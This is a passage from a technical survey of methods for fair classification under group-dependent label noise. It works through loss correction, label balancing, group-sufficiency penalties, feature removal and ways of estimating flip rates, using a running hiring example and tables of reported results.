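w(g) × ℓ(prediction, observed label) − β(g) × [π̃(g) × ℓ(prediction, 1) + (1 − π̃(g)) × ℓ(prediction, 0)].

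In group B, for example, π̃ is 0.3. The weights w and β can differ between groups and replace the flip rates. The method also aims to correct selection bias, in which positive examples from one group are missing from the data.

The paper splits the expected loss into three parts: the loss on the true labels, the difference between the groups' average losses on the observed labels, and a penalty related to the disagreement between observed and true labels. The second part is meant to make the classifier fair without a constraint. The paper argues that the best classifier minimises all three parts at once, but this is not true in the running example. Accepting the strong in both groups gives observed error rates of 25% in A and 35% in B. Rejecting everyone in B reduces the difference from 10 points to 5, so the second part is smaller for the wrong rule. The analysis also assumes that a person's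 features are independent of the group, which the paper describes as unrealistic.

B-FARL adjusts w and β during training by alternating small changes to the model with small changes to these weights. This took 0.83 minutes, compared with 20.51 minutes for group-weighted peer loss. But both steps reduce the same loss, which always falls when w gets smaller or β gets larger. The weights therefore have no best values, and the outcome depends on the step size and when training stops. On COMPAS, raising β improved both accuracy and fairness up to a point, after which accuracy declined.

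The experiments covered Adult, German credit and COMPAS, with average flip rates from 0.1 to 0.5. At an average of 0.5, at least one group's rates must add up to 1 or more, which the theory does not cover. B-FARL generally had the highest F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, and smaller fairness violations than group-weighted peer loss. On Adult the two methods were very close. In these tests, some positive examples from one group were also missing from the training data. When the researchers fixed the flip rates and varied the number of missing positives instead, B-FARL had a clearer lead.

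A further test used ten simulated datasets with correct labels. B-FARL had an F1 score of 98.5% and a TPR gap of 0.7 percentage points, almost the same as ordinary training. Group-weighted peer loss had a higher F1 score, 99.0%, but a larger gap, 1.1 points. The paper suggests that peer loss may overcorrect, but the differences are smaller than the variation between datasets.

### Adding flips instead of correcting them

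Liu and Wang (2021), in *Can Less be More?*, propose randomly flipping more labels until the two flip rates are equal. Ordinary training then still tends toward the right classifier, so no correction is needed.

In group B, this means changing some negative labels to positive. If each negative label changes with probability ε, the new rates are e1 = 0.4 × (1 − ε) and e0 = ε. They are equal when ε = 2/7, at about 29%. Of the 700 negative labels, 200 become positive, including some that the assessors had wrongly marked as negative.

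| Applicants in B | Share positive before | Share positive after |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 45% | 61% |
| Weak | 15% | 39% |

The number of wrong labels rises from 200 to about 286, but most strong applicants now have positive labels. A classifier trained in the ordinary way therefore accepts strong applicants and rejects weak ones.

The extra flips destroy information, so balancing helps only if correcting the loss would cause some other error. Liu and Wang compare upper bounds on the error of both approaches. Balancing has the better bound if the error in the estimated flip rates is large compared with the difference between the two true rates. If the rates are known exactly, correction has the better bound. Balancing still requires knowing which rate is higher and when the two have become equal. Liu and Wang infer this from how often neighbouring examples have the same label, assuming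 that each example has the same true label as its two nearest neighbours. This assumption is false in the running example, where a quarter of strong applicants are unqualified.

Their experiments, which came later, also tested the corrected loss and peer loss. On FairFace, a collection of 108,501 face photographs, they flipped 40% of positive and 20% of negative training labels.

| Method | Accuracy |
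|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.3% |
| Corrected loss, estimated rates | 85.5% |
| Corrected loss, wrong rates with the right sum | 58.3% |
| Peer loss | 84.1% |
| Ordinary training after balancing | 81.9% |
| Peer loss after balancing | 87.7% |

The corrected loss worked well with estimated rates but was much worse than no correction when the rates were wrong. Natarajan and colleagues had found their methods fairly robust to such errors, but they changed the rates by at most 0.4 on smaller datasets and reported the average effect. At low noise levels, all these methods performed similarly.

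To make the classifier fair, the method raises the flip rate of the group with the more reliable labels until it matches the other group's. Liu and Wang state that equalising the observed TPR and FPR then equalises the true ones. The formula behind this theorem holds only for a base rate of one half, and the printed version swaps the TPR and the FPR. As with Wang and colleagues' Theorem 2, a gap can remain if the groups have different base rates. The method also deliberately corrupts correct labels. To match group B after balancing, about 286 of group A's 1,000 labels would have to become wrong.

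In the fairness experiments, the flip rate in both directions was 20% for one group and 40% for the other. The cells again give accuracy and then the fairness violation under equalized odds.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Group-weighted peer loss | Logistic regression after balancing | Peer loss after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 72.7% / 6.5% | 71.2% / 3.0% | 71.9% / 3.2% | 73.0% / 1.7% |
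| COMPAS | 62.6% / 2.9% | 66.0% / 7.6% | 66.2% / 6.1% | 64.2% / 3.6% |
| FairFace | 87.0% / 5.9% | 87.5% / 4.7% | 88.2% / 1.4% | 87.9% / 0.3% |

Balancing followed by peer loss had the smallest violation on Adult and FairFace, but on COMPAS uncorrected logistic regression did. Group-weighted peer loss was more accurate on COMPAS than uncorrected logistic regression, but its violation was more than twice as large. Liu and Wang suggest that the dataset's ten features contain too little information for balancing to help much.

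## Does the noise model also correct risk scores?

A yes-or-no decision depends only on which side of a cut-off a person falls, so a method such as Blum and Stangl's reweighting can get every decision right while its probabilities are wrong. Wrong probabilities matter when people use the score itself. For example, a judge may read it as the chance of reoffending, or two hospitals may apply different cut-offs to it. True and false positive rates describe one cut-off at a time, whereas group sufficiency requires each score to correspond to the same true probability in every group.

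Suppose the running example also included some middling applicants in group A, 45% of whom are qualified. A score that matches the recorded labels gives them 0.45. It also gives 0.45 to the strong applicants in group B, because 45% of them have positive labels, even though 75% are qualified. The score looks fair on the recorded labels, but an employer who accepts everyone with at least 0.45 therefore demands much more of group B.

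### From recorded to true probabilities

Under group-dependent noise, flip rates are all one needs to convert a score's recorded meaning into its true one. If a share q of a group's members with a given score have positive labels, the share who are truly positive is

p = (q − e0(g)) / (1 − e1(g) − e0(g)).

For the strong applicants in B, this gives 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. If the flip rates are the same in every group, the conversion is too. A score that satisfies group sufficiency on the recorded labels then also satisfies it on the true ones, which is not guaranteed for equalized odds.

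In their 2025 paper on group sufficiency, Zhang and colleagues analyse what happens when the flip rates differ. They assume group-dependent noise and an invertible transition matrix for each group, which with two labels means that e1(g) + e0(g) is not 1. They measure unfairness by the sufficiency gap. For each score, this compares the true probability in one group with the true probability among everyone who has that score, and averages the absolute differences.

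Their Theorem 4.1 splits this difference into two parts. With two labels, let q(g) be the share of positive labels at a given score in group g and q the share among everyone with that score. Let D(g) = 1 − e1(g) − e0(g), and let e0 and D without a group be averages over the population. The difference is then

[q(g) − q]/D(g) + {[q − e0(g)]/D(g) − (q − e0)/D}.

The first part, the posterior shift, is unfairness already visible in the recorded labels. The second part, the noise matrix mismatch, can remain even when the recorded labels show no unfairness.

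The formula is not exact in general. If equally many people from A and B have a score of 0.45, it gives a difference of 0.45/0.6 − 0.45/0.8 ≈ 19 percentage points for B and 11 for A. In fact, 60% of these people are qualified, so both differences are 15 points. The proof uses one average matrix at every score, which assumes that the qualified people with a given score come from the two groups in the same proportions as in the population. In this example, 62.5% of the qualified people with that score come from B. Converting each group's probability separately avoids this problem and still supports the conclusion that, if flip rates differ, a score that is fair on the recorded labels is generally unfair on the true ones.

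Zhang and colleagues state one exception, when the two conversions happen to give the same answer. With two labels, this can occur at only one recorded probability. If A's labels are correct and 30% of B's flip in each direction, it occurs at 50%, where the flips cancel out. In the running example, it occurs at a recorded probability of zero. A score that sorts people from both groups into several risk levels would still be unfair at the other levels.

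Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved that ordinary training tends toward scores that satisfy group sufficiency on the training labels, so this kind of unfairness can arise without anyone imposing a constraint. Trying to improve a score can also make the unfairness worse. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) studied synthetic data modelled on the records of 48,784 patient-years. A model predicted medical spending, a stand-in for health needs, to choose patients for extra care. At the same score, White patients had higher spending and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race to the model made spending about equal at a given score but widened the gap in chronic conditions. The mechanism is the same as with flipped labels, even though spending is an amount.

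### A penalty for what the group still reveals

To correct the score, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. It estimates the conditional mutual information I(Y; G | S), which measures how much a person's group reveals about the true label once the score is known. This quantity is zero exactly when group sufficiency holds. With two labels, they prove that

sufficiency gap ≤ √(I/2).

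For the people with a score of 0.45, I is about 0.048, so the bound is 15.5 percentage points, just above the actual gap of 15.

Nobody observes the true labels, so the algorithm estimates the penalty with the help of the transition matrices:

1. One small model learns to predict the true label from the score alone, and another from the score and the group. Forward correction turns their predictions into predictions of the recorded labels.
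2. The algorithm compares the two models' logarithmic losses, using backward correction to estimate what the losses would be on the true labels. If knowing the group improves the predictions, the score means different things in different groups.
3. The main model changes to reduce its ordinary loss plus λ times this difference, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cycle then repeats.

Both small models need the matrix for each person's group, even the one that does not use the group to predict. Anyone using the method must therefore know or estimate every group's flip rates and know the group of everyone in the training data. The finished score does not need the group as an input.

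A second version penalises the formula in Theorem 4.1 directly. It performed worse in the experiments, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to harder optimisation and limited data. The average matrix in the formula may also have contributed.

### How much the penalty helped

The experiments covered eight datasets and combined the penalty with seven losses, including ordinary cross-entropy, forward and backward correction, and peer loss. In four datasets, the researchers flipped labels in only one group, at a rate of 40% in the law student dataset and 75% in the other three. They evaluated the results against correct test labels.

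The table shows results for ordinary training when the flips affected particular classes and the algorithm knew the true matrices. Each cell gives the AUC (0.5 is no better than chance), followed by the sufficiency gap in percentage points.

| Dataset | No penalty | With penalty | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, three brackets | 0.731 / 4.0 | 0.736 / 3.3 | 0.854 / 0.3 |
| Adult | 0.899 / 2.9 | 0.903 / 1.6 | 0.919 / 1.3 |
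| Law students | 0.581 / 10.8 | 0.708 / 7.2 | 0.838 / 1.8 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.741 / 7.5 | 0.748 / 6.5 | 0.825 / 4.6 |

The penalty reduced the gap on all four datasets, but Adult was the only one where it came close to the result with true labels. Across all seven losses and both kinds of artificial flips, it reduced the gap in 37 of 56 comparisons and increased it in 15. Many of the differences are small relative to the variation between the three runs.

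The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 7.2%, matches a fall from 10.0 to 2.8 percentage points on Adult with backward correction, where the AUC also rose from 0.540 to 0.878. In this test, 75% of women's labels were flipped in each direction, so a woman's recorded label was usually the opposite of the true one. Wang and colleagues require the two flip rates to add up to less than 1, which rules out such data. An algorithm that knows the flip rates can still learn from these labels by treating them as reversed, so this test is unusually favourable to a method with the right rates.

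Scores can also be useless even when the gap is small. Among law students, the smallest gap for class-specific flips was 5.0 points, but the model that produced it had an AUC of 0.257, meaning it usually ranked students who failed the bar exam above students who passed.

The benefit depended heavily on the matrices. The next table shows results for ordinary training on Adult, with women's labels flipped at the same rate in both directions.

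| Flip rate among women | No penalty | Penalty, true matrices | Penalty, estimated matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.760 / 9.3 | 0.878 / 2.2 | 0.782 / 6.1 |
| 80% | 0.476 / 9.0 | 0.831 / 4.7 | 0.622 / 10.1 |

At 60%, estimated matrices still reduced the gap usefully, but at 80% the gap was larger than without the penalty. These results also depended on choosing the training settings with correct validation labels. With estimated matrices and settings chosen using noisy labels, a penalised model had the lowest gap in six of eight tests. But on Adult with uniform flips, the model with the lowest gap had an AUC of only 0.552.

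The other four datasets had real labelling errors, and the gains were small. For online comments, clothing photographs and CIFAR-10 images, ordinary training left a gap of less than one percentage point, so there was little to correct. The fourth dataset contains exam results for 856 students, with biased human judgments as the recorded labels. The penalty reduced the gap from 5.0 to 4.7 points with ordinary training and from 7.8 to 5.1 with backward correction. Training on the true labels also left a gap of 5.0 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the real errors did not follow the noise model and that their choices of groups and labels had left little label bias in three of the datasets.

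### Leaving out features

A simpler remedy is to leave some features out of the model. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that an extra feature can make the best predictions worse when the labels are biased. This should not happen with correct labels and enough data.

Suppose a model predicts the recorded label from features X, and someone considers adding a feature Z. The change in mean squared error on the true label is

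V − 2C.

V is the variance that the new feature Z adds to the predictions among people with the same X. C is the average covariance, among those same people, between the new predictions and the true label. If the labels are correct, C equals V and the error falls by V. If C is zero or negative, the error rises.

In the running example, leaving out the group feature gives all strong applicants a score of 0.60 and all weak ones a score of 0.20. Group does not help predict qualification once the strength of the application is known, so C is zero. V is 0.0125, and leaving out group reduces the mean squared distance from the true probabilities from 0.025 to 0.0125. The scores are still too low, but a given score now corresponds to the same true probability in both groups.

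This remedy doesn't require flip rates, but it requires a judgment about how the feature relates to the unobserved truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, for a model that is linear in Z, one should drop the feature if its correlations with the recorded and true labels have opposite signs among people with the same X. For example, if two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, and may be less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to the model would then improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of crime.

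One experiment tested this idea on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. It compared a model that used age and past arrests with a larger one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because actual offending is unknown, the experiment simulated it under a range of assumptions. The smaller model was better when people in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, and the larger model was better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The choice of model therefore depends on an assumption about offending that the experiment can't test.

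In a more direct test, they trained two models to predict medical costs, using the same synthetic patient data as Mhasawade and colleagues. One model used 150 predictors, and the other used the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographics. Patients counted as high-need if they had at least three chronic diseases the following year. For every programme size tested, the smaller model selected more high-need patients and more Black patients.

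### Rubrics for choosing features

These results don't provide a general procedure for deciding which features to keep. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose keeping only what experts consider relevant. They worked with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then added a random bonus averaging b points to men's scores and subtracted a similar amount from women's, with b between 0 and 2.5. These changes are a numerical version of group-dependent noise.

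People usually prepare such applications for a model by turning the text into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent its content. Isley and colleagues compared embeddings with 396 rubric items they had developed with admissions staff, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. Language models extracted the items from each application.

To measure bias, they made male and female versions of the same application by changing names, pronouns and other cues. They prove that the average difference between the predicted scores for the two versions is

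difference without added bias + 2b × change in the predicted probability that the applicant is male.

A model can therefore learn this kind of bias only to the extent that its features reveal the group. With embeddings, the predicted probability changed by 0.91. The difference without added bias was −0.64 points, so at b = 2.5 the male version should score about 3.9 points higher.

| Features | AUC for predicting gender |
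|---|---|
| Embeddings of the original text | 99.6% |
| Embeddings after removing gender cues | 81.3% |
| Rubric items | 61.7% |

If the programme admitted the 20% with the highest predicted scores, it would admit almost no women at b = 2.5 using the embedding model. The rubric model showed virtually no bias between the two versions at any level of b. Using it also produced the most gender-balanced classes, with the highest original scores. It predicted the original scores better than the embedding model did, but the biased scores less well.

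The design favoured the rubric, because the researchers based it on the officers' scoring guide. A second test avoided this by using students' first-year grades in quantitative courses as the truth and adding a similar bias to them. The rubric model again selected students with higher actual grades than the embedding model did. Neither test included a loss corrected with flip rates or their numerical equivalent, so they don't show whether the rubric or such a correction works better.

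The rubric offered less protection when the bias acted through one of its own features. In another experiment, Isley and colleagues raised the scores of business, economics and engineering majors, who were disproportionately men, and lowered everyone else's. The rubric model still treated male and female versions of an application alike and admitted more women than the embedding model. But it learned to overvalue those majors, and as the bias grew, the students it admitted came to have lower original scores than those the embedding model admitted.

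## Where do the flip rates come from?

The corrected loss and most related methods need the flip rates as inputs, but an employer who has only the biased records can't calculate them. In group B of the running example, 45% of the strong applicants and 15% of the weak ones have positive labels. If no unqualified applicant has a positive label, each of these figures equals (1 − e1) times the share of those applicants who are qualified. Many combinations of e1 and the two shares would produce the same 45% and 15%.

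| Flip rate e1 | Strong applicants who are qualified | Weak applicants who are qualified | Best rule for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 15% | Reject everyone |
| 25% | 60% | 20% | Accept the strong |
| 40% | 75% | 25% | Accept the strong |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | Accept the strong |

Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, meaning that several values fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Records on a million more applicants would make the 45% and the 15% more precise, but would not help us tell which row is correct.

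The records do limit the flip rates. Even if all the strong applicants are qualified, 45% of them have positive labels, so e1 can't exceed 55%. Similarly, 15% of the weak applicants have positive labels, so e0 can't exceed 15%, even if none of them are qualified. Every pair of rates within these limits fits the data. The same reasoning allows rates of up to 25% in each direction for group A, even though all its labels are correct. Narrowing the range further requires an assumption or information from outside the records.

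### Anchor points

An anchor point is a person whose true label is certain from their features. If someone is certainly qualified, a negative label must be a flip, so the share of negative labels among such people equals e1. Likewise, the share of positive labels among people who are certainly unqualified equals e0.

The usual procedure picks anchor points automatically. It trains a model to predict the observed label, then treats the person with the highest predicted probability of a positive label as certainly positive and the person with the lowest as certainly negative. Patrini and colleagues estimated the transition matrix this way in the experiments where they did not supply it.

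The running example has no anchor points, since a quarter of the strong applicants are unqualified and a quarter of the weak ones are qualified. The procedure still produces estimates. In group B, the highest probability is 45% and the lowest is 15%, so it estimates e1 at 55% and e0 at 15%, when the true rates are 40% and zero. In group A, it estimates both flip rates at 25%, although no label is wrong. Without real anchor points, the method always returns the upper limits of the flip rates, because it counts every surprising label as a flip.

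Small samples can instead make the estimate of e1 too low, because the highest of several thousand predicted probabilities is often an overestimate.

An employer may be able to find better anchor points by hand, for example applicants who have already done the same job well elsewhere. This works only if assessors reject such people as often as they reject other qualified applicants. If prejudice mostly affects borderline cases, the estimated flip rate will be too low.

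### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang developed for class-conditional noise, uses many people instead of the two most extreme ones. It estimates how many people have each combination of true and observed label. Wang and colleagues apply it to each group separately:

1. Train a classifier on the observed labels and compute each person's probability of a positive and of a negative label.
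2. For each label, average that label's predicted probability over the group members who have it. This average becomes the threshold for that label.
3. Count a person as truly positive if the probability of a positive label reaches the positive threshold, and as truly negative if the probability of a negative label reaches the negative one.
4. Compare these presumed true labels with the observed ones, rescale the counts to match the number of positive and negative labels in the data, and read off the flip rates.

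In group B, the 300 people with positive labels have an average predicted probability of 37.5%, which is the threshold for positives. The 500 strong applicants are above it at 45%, so they all count as truly positive. The threshold for negatives is 73%, and the weak applicants have an 85% probability of a negative label, so they all count as truly negative.

| Group B | Positive label | Negative label |
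|---|---|---|
| Presumed positive (strong) | 225 | 275 |
| Presumed negative (weak) | 75 | 425 |

The estimates are therefore e1 = 275/500 = 55% and e0 = 75/500 = 15%, the same as with anchor points. In group A, the method again gives flip rates of 25%. Confident learning works well when the features almost determine the true label, but otherwise it counts ordinary unpredictability as mislabeling. This may be one reason the corrections lowered accuracy on the unaltered Adult data, where Wang and colleagues used estimated rates.

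They also tested the estimated flip rates on data with artificial flips. The table shows accuracy, the largest gap between groups in TPR or FPR, and how many percentage points accuracy changes when the estimated flip rates replace the true ones.

| Dataset | Corrected loss, estimated rates | Change in accuracy | Peer loss, estimated rates | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.0% / 1.4% | −5.2 | 75.1% / 1.7% | −1.9 |
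| COMPAS arrests, two groups | 62.3% / 0.4% | +0.6 | 65.3% / 1.1% | +1.5 |
| COMPAS arrests, four groups | 58.8% / 2.5% | −6.9 | 57.6% / 1.4% | −2.7 |
| COMPAS violent crime, four groups | 55.4% / 7.8% | +2.3 | 52.7% / 0.7% | −2.9 |
| German credit | 71.5% / 11.1% | +3.0 | 70.5% / 1.6% | +0.5 |
| Law students | 89.9% / 2.0% | −0.3 | 90.3% / 0.6% | 0.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their methods do about equally well with true and estimated flip rates. The results support this for peer loss, but with estimated rates the corrected loss lost most of its advantage in the two cases where it had improved accuracy most, Adult and the arrest data with four groups. Its accuracy on Adult also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

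Wang and colleagues' Theorem 5 bounds the effect of errors in the rates. If the estimated rates, and the coefficients of the corrected loss that depend on them, are all within τ of their true values, the resulting classifier's average corrected loss on the training data exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most 4τ times the maximum loss. Confident learning doesn't guarantee that τ becomes arbitrarily small with enough data, although Wang and colleagues say it will. In the running example, the estimate of e1 stays at 55% however many applicants there are. The coefficients for a positive label in B are then 2.83 and −1.83 instead of 1.67 and −0.67, so τ is about 1.2 and the bound is too large to be useful.

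### A separate model for each group

*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) introduces DeCoLe, which uses confident learning to find individual wrong labels instead of estimating flip rates. DeCoLe trains a separate classifier for each group to predict each person's probability of a positive label. It flags a negative label if that probability is at least the average for people in the same group who are recorded as positive. It flags a positive label if the probability is at most the average for those recorded as negative. One can then delete the flagged examples or ask an expert to check them.

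In group B, DeCoLe would flag the 275 negative labels of strong applicants and the 75 positive labels of weak ones. Of these 350 labels, 150 are wrong. DeCoLe would miss the other 50 wrong labels, which are the negative labels of qualified weak applicants. Deleting the flagged examples would reduce the share of wrong labels in B from 20% to 8%, and a classifier trained on the rest would accept strong applicants and reject weak ones. But DeCoLe would also flag 250 correct labels in group A, and the remaining data would make every strong applicant look qualified.

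The method did much better in a simulation in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025). The simulation had 10,000 people, each with two features, and 30% of the people were in a minority group. The table shows the results when 30% of the minority's positive labels and 20% of the majority's negative labels were flipped. Co-teaching trains two networks that choose reliable examples for each other.

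| Method | Wrong labels found, minority | Wrong labels found, majority | Correct among unflagged labels, minority | Correct among unflagged labels, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoLe | 69.1% | 70.3% | 93.9% | 95.9% |
| Ordinary confident learning | 33.6% | 59.4% | 86.9% | 94.5% |
| Co-teaching | 33.7% | 56.7% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Random selection | 8.6% | 9.7% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

The design favours a separate model for each group. The lines that best separate positives from negatives in each group are almost perpendicular, so a single linear classifier mostly learns the majority's pattern. The features are also unusually informative. With the settings listed in the 2023 paper and equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best possible rule would misclassify roughly 2% of the minority and 4% of the majority, compared with 25% in the running example.

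The theory requires something similar, because both of its theorems assume, in effect, that the features reveal the true label. In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues prove that DeCoLe finds all the wrong labels and no others if every flip rate is below one half and everyone in a group with the same true label gets the same predicted probability. A second theorem lets the predictions vary, but only within limits that keep them on the correct side of the thresholds.

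Li and colleagues also tested DeCoLe on real errors, using social media posts that had two labels each. The observed label came from asking people directly whether a post was hate speech. The reference label combined ratings of eight aspects, such as whether the post incites violence, after the dataset's creators had removed inconsistent raters. Posts were grouped by whom they targeted. In the 2023 test, with posts about young adults and seniors, DeCoLe found more wrong labels than ordinary confident learning, and about the same share of its flags were correct. The 2025 test used four groups by sexuality, three by race and two by gender. DeCoLe found a larger share of the wrong labels than any other method tested in every group except posts about men, where it came second. The results are encouraging but come from one dataset, and the text of a post may reveal more about whether it is hateful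 than a job application reveals about a person's ability.

### Asking several people

Repeated annotation can reveal flip rates even when nobody knows who is truly qualified, provided that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose half of group B is qualified, and two assessors each reject 40% of the qualified applicants and all of the unqualified ones. Each assessor approves 30% of the group, and both approve 50% × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18%. If we know only these approval rates and that neither assessor approves unqualified applicants, we can recover the flip rate and the base rate. The second assessor approves 18/30, or 60%, of the people the first approves. Since all of these people are qualified, e1 must be 40%, and the base rate must be 0.3/0.6 = 50%. If assessors can also approve unqualified people, the calculation generally requires a third assessor.

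The calculation fails if the assessors share a prejudice, which is a serious weakness because discrimination often comes from shared prejudice. Suppose both assessors reject 20% of the qualified applicants because of their background, and each independently overlooks a quarter of the others. Each still overlooks 40% of the qualified applicants in total, but both now approve 22.5% of the group. The calculation gives a flip rate of 25% and a base rate of 40%, because it relies on disagreement between assessors to detect mistakes. If they all rejected the same people, the estimated flip rate would be zero.

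Many projects take a majority vote instead of estimating the flip rates. If independent assessors each overlook 40% of the qualified applicants, three assessors voting together overlook 35% and five overlook 32%. But if each overlooks 60%, three voting together overlook 65% and five overlook 68%, so adding assessors makes the labels worse.

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) analyse both possibilities in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*. They study the gap between two groups' shares of positive labels. As the crowd grows, the gap after a vote approaches the gap in the true labels exponentially fast, provided enough annotators are reliable. For example, if the good annotators are right 80% of the time and the others might always be wrong, more than 62.5% of the crowd must be good. For small crowds, they prove an upper limit on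 the gap after voting. If all annotators lean the same way, this limit grows with the square root of their number, and Singer and colleagues warn that voting can then accumulate bias.

A better rule would give more weight to accurate annotators, but Singer and colleagues note that error rates are hard to identify without some true labels, especially if the rates depend on the features of the task. Their algorithm, FairCrowd, enforces demographic parity instead of estimating flips, by adjusting the combined labels until the groups have nearly equal shares of positives.

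### Checking a small sample

The most direct way to estimate the flip rates is to carefully check a random sample of labels. In group B, 200 of the 700 people with negative labels are qualified, so checking 100 of the 700 should find about 29 qualified people. Scaled up to all 700, that gives an estimate of about 200. If a check also confirms that the 300 positive labels are correct, the group has about 500 qualified people, and e1 is about 200/500 = 40%. By chance alone, the estimate from such a sample could easily be anywhere from about 32% to 46%. Each group needs its own sample, which becomes expensive when there are many groups.

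The sample must also be representative. Suppose only strong applicants complain about being rejected, and the employer checks only complaints. Of the 275 strong applicants with negative labels, 150 are qualified. Applying this share to all 700 negative labels gives a flip rate of 56%, which is above 55%, the highest rate consistent with the data.

Checking only the people with positive labels reveals nothing about e1. An employer or a bank would have to accept a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject to learn how many good ones it turns away. Even a careful check may repeat the original prejudice if the checkers share it.

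Li and colleagues found that few datasets contain observed labels, better labels and people's groups, and they cite privacy, organisations' fear of liability and the cost of good labels as reasons. Patrini and colleagues had curated labels for some of their clothing photographs, but nobody can check a job applicant's ability the way they can recheck a photograph. Where verified labels exist, they can also help with instance-dependent noise.

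### Equal base rates and two worldviews

If we assume that both groups have the same base rate, we can calculate the flip rate without extra data. According to group A's labels, which are correct, half of the group is qualified. Suppose half of group B is also qualified, but only 30% have positive labels. If no unqualified applicant in B has a positive label, e1 must be 40%. Otherwise, the assumption gives only the difference, e1 − e0 = 0.4. In this example, the difference is still enough to make the right decisions, because the threshold for accepting someone depends only on it.

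Blum and Stangl's reweighting relies on the same premise. In *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck build a similar idea into a statistical model. They treat the unbiased label as a hidden variable and aim for demographic parity by requiring certain variables in the model to be independent. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, Anchlia and Choi also infer hidden fair labels, which they use to train classifiers and to estimate how fair a classifier is.

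Whether equal base rates are a reasonable assumption is partly a factual question and partly a moral one. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities on which a decision should depend, such as ability, from the imperfect measurements of them, such as test results. They call the first the construct space and the second the observed space. They describe two worldviews about how the two are related:

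- "What you see is what you get" holds that the measurements reflect people's real qualities fairly accurately. If fewer people in group B have positive labels, fewer of them are qualified.
- "We're all equal" holds that the groups are essentially alike in the qualities that matter. If fewer people in group B have positive labels, the measurements must be biased.

The case for "We're all equal" is strongest where independent evidence points to similar behaviour but different treatment, as with drug use and drug arrests in the United States. The worldview can also be a moral position. If group B has worse test results because its schools are worse, someone may argue that applicants shouldn't be disadvantaged by that injustice, and that a decision-maker should treat the groups as equal even if their current skills differ. The meaning of the true label then changes from "able to do the job now"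 to something closer to "would have been able to do it under fair conditions".

The other worldview is most convincing when the outcome is real, measurable and unevenly distributed. Li and colleagues point out that some diseases are more common in certain populations and that hate speech may target some groups more than others. If a hospital assumed equal rates for such a disease, it would mistake healthy people in one group for undiagnosed patients. But this worldview accepts the records at face value, which is hard to defend when there is evidence that the people who produced them discriminated.

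Someone who treats labels as noisy can believe both that assessors overlooked qualified people in group B and that the groups have different base rates. For instance, if 40% of group B were qualified, the correct flip rate would be 25%, but assuming equal base rates would still give a flip rate of 40%.

### Planning for the worst case

*Fair Learning with Biased Labels* (Liou, 2026) proposes a way to train a classifier without settling on one set of flip rates. The model assumes that unbiased labels exist in the construct space and that group-dependent noise corrupts them. Because the noise process is uncertain, the method is minimax, meaning it looks for the classifier that performs best in the worst case.

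To apply this reasoning to the running example, suppose we know only that e1 in group B is between zero and the 55% limit, and that e0 is zero. The table shows how many errors each rule makes on the true labels.

| Rule for group B | Errors if e1 = 0 | Errors if e1 = 40% | Errors if e1 = 55% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the strong | 350 | 250 | 167 | 350 |
| Reject everyone | 300 | 500 | 667 | 667 |
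| Accept everyone | 700 | 500 | 333 | 700 |
| Accept the weak | 650 | 750 | 833 | 833 |

Accepting the strong applicants has the best worst case, so a minimax method would choose it. Compared with rejecting everyone, it would make 50 more errors if the labels were correct and 500 fewer if e1 were 55%.

*Fair Learning with Biased Labels* shows that the minimax problem is equivalent to minimising a corrected risk, which is the error on the observed labels minus a correction given by an explicit formula. An algorithm can compute this risk from the biased data alone. The example suggests why such a correction makes sense. When only positives flip, a rule's true errors equal its observed errors, minus the overlooked people it accepts, plus the overlooked people it rejects. At e1 = 40%, the rule that accepts the strong has 350 − 150 + 50 = 250 true errors.

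On semi-synthetic data, Liou's methods were more accurate and fairer than training without constraints when measured on the unbiased distribution. Liou argues that the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes partly from measuring accuracy on biased labels. These tests support that argument only for the noise model that generated their data.

A minimax method also requires deciding which flip rates to consider possible, instead of estimating the rate itself. In the example, accepting the strong applicants has the best worst case only if the upper limit on e1 is above 14%. Someone convinced that assessors overlook at most 10% of qualified applicants would reject everyone. The 55% limit comes from the data, but it is so high that using it means taking the possibility of severe bias seriously.

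### What a wrong rate does

A wrong flip rate moves the cut-off for the group. Suppose the true rates in group B are e1 = 40% and e0 = 0, and an algorithm correctly assumes that e0 is zero but uses an estimate ê for e1. It accepts people whose probability of a positive label exceeds (1 − ê)/2. Since that probability is 0.6 times the true probability of being qualified, the algorithm in effect accepts people whose true probability exceeds

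(1 − ê)/1.2.

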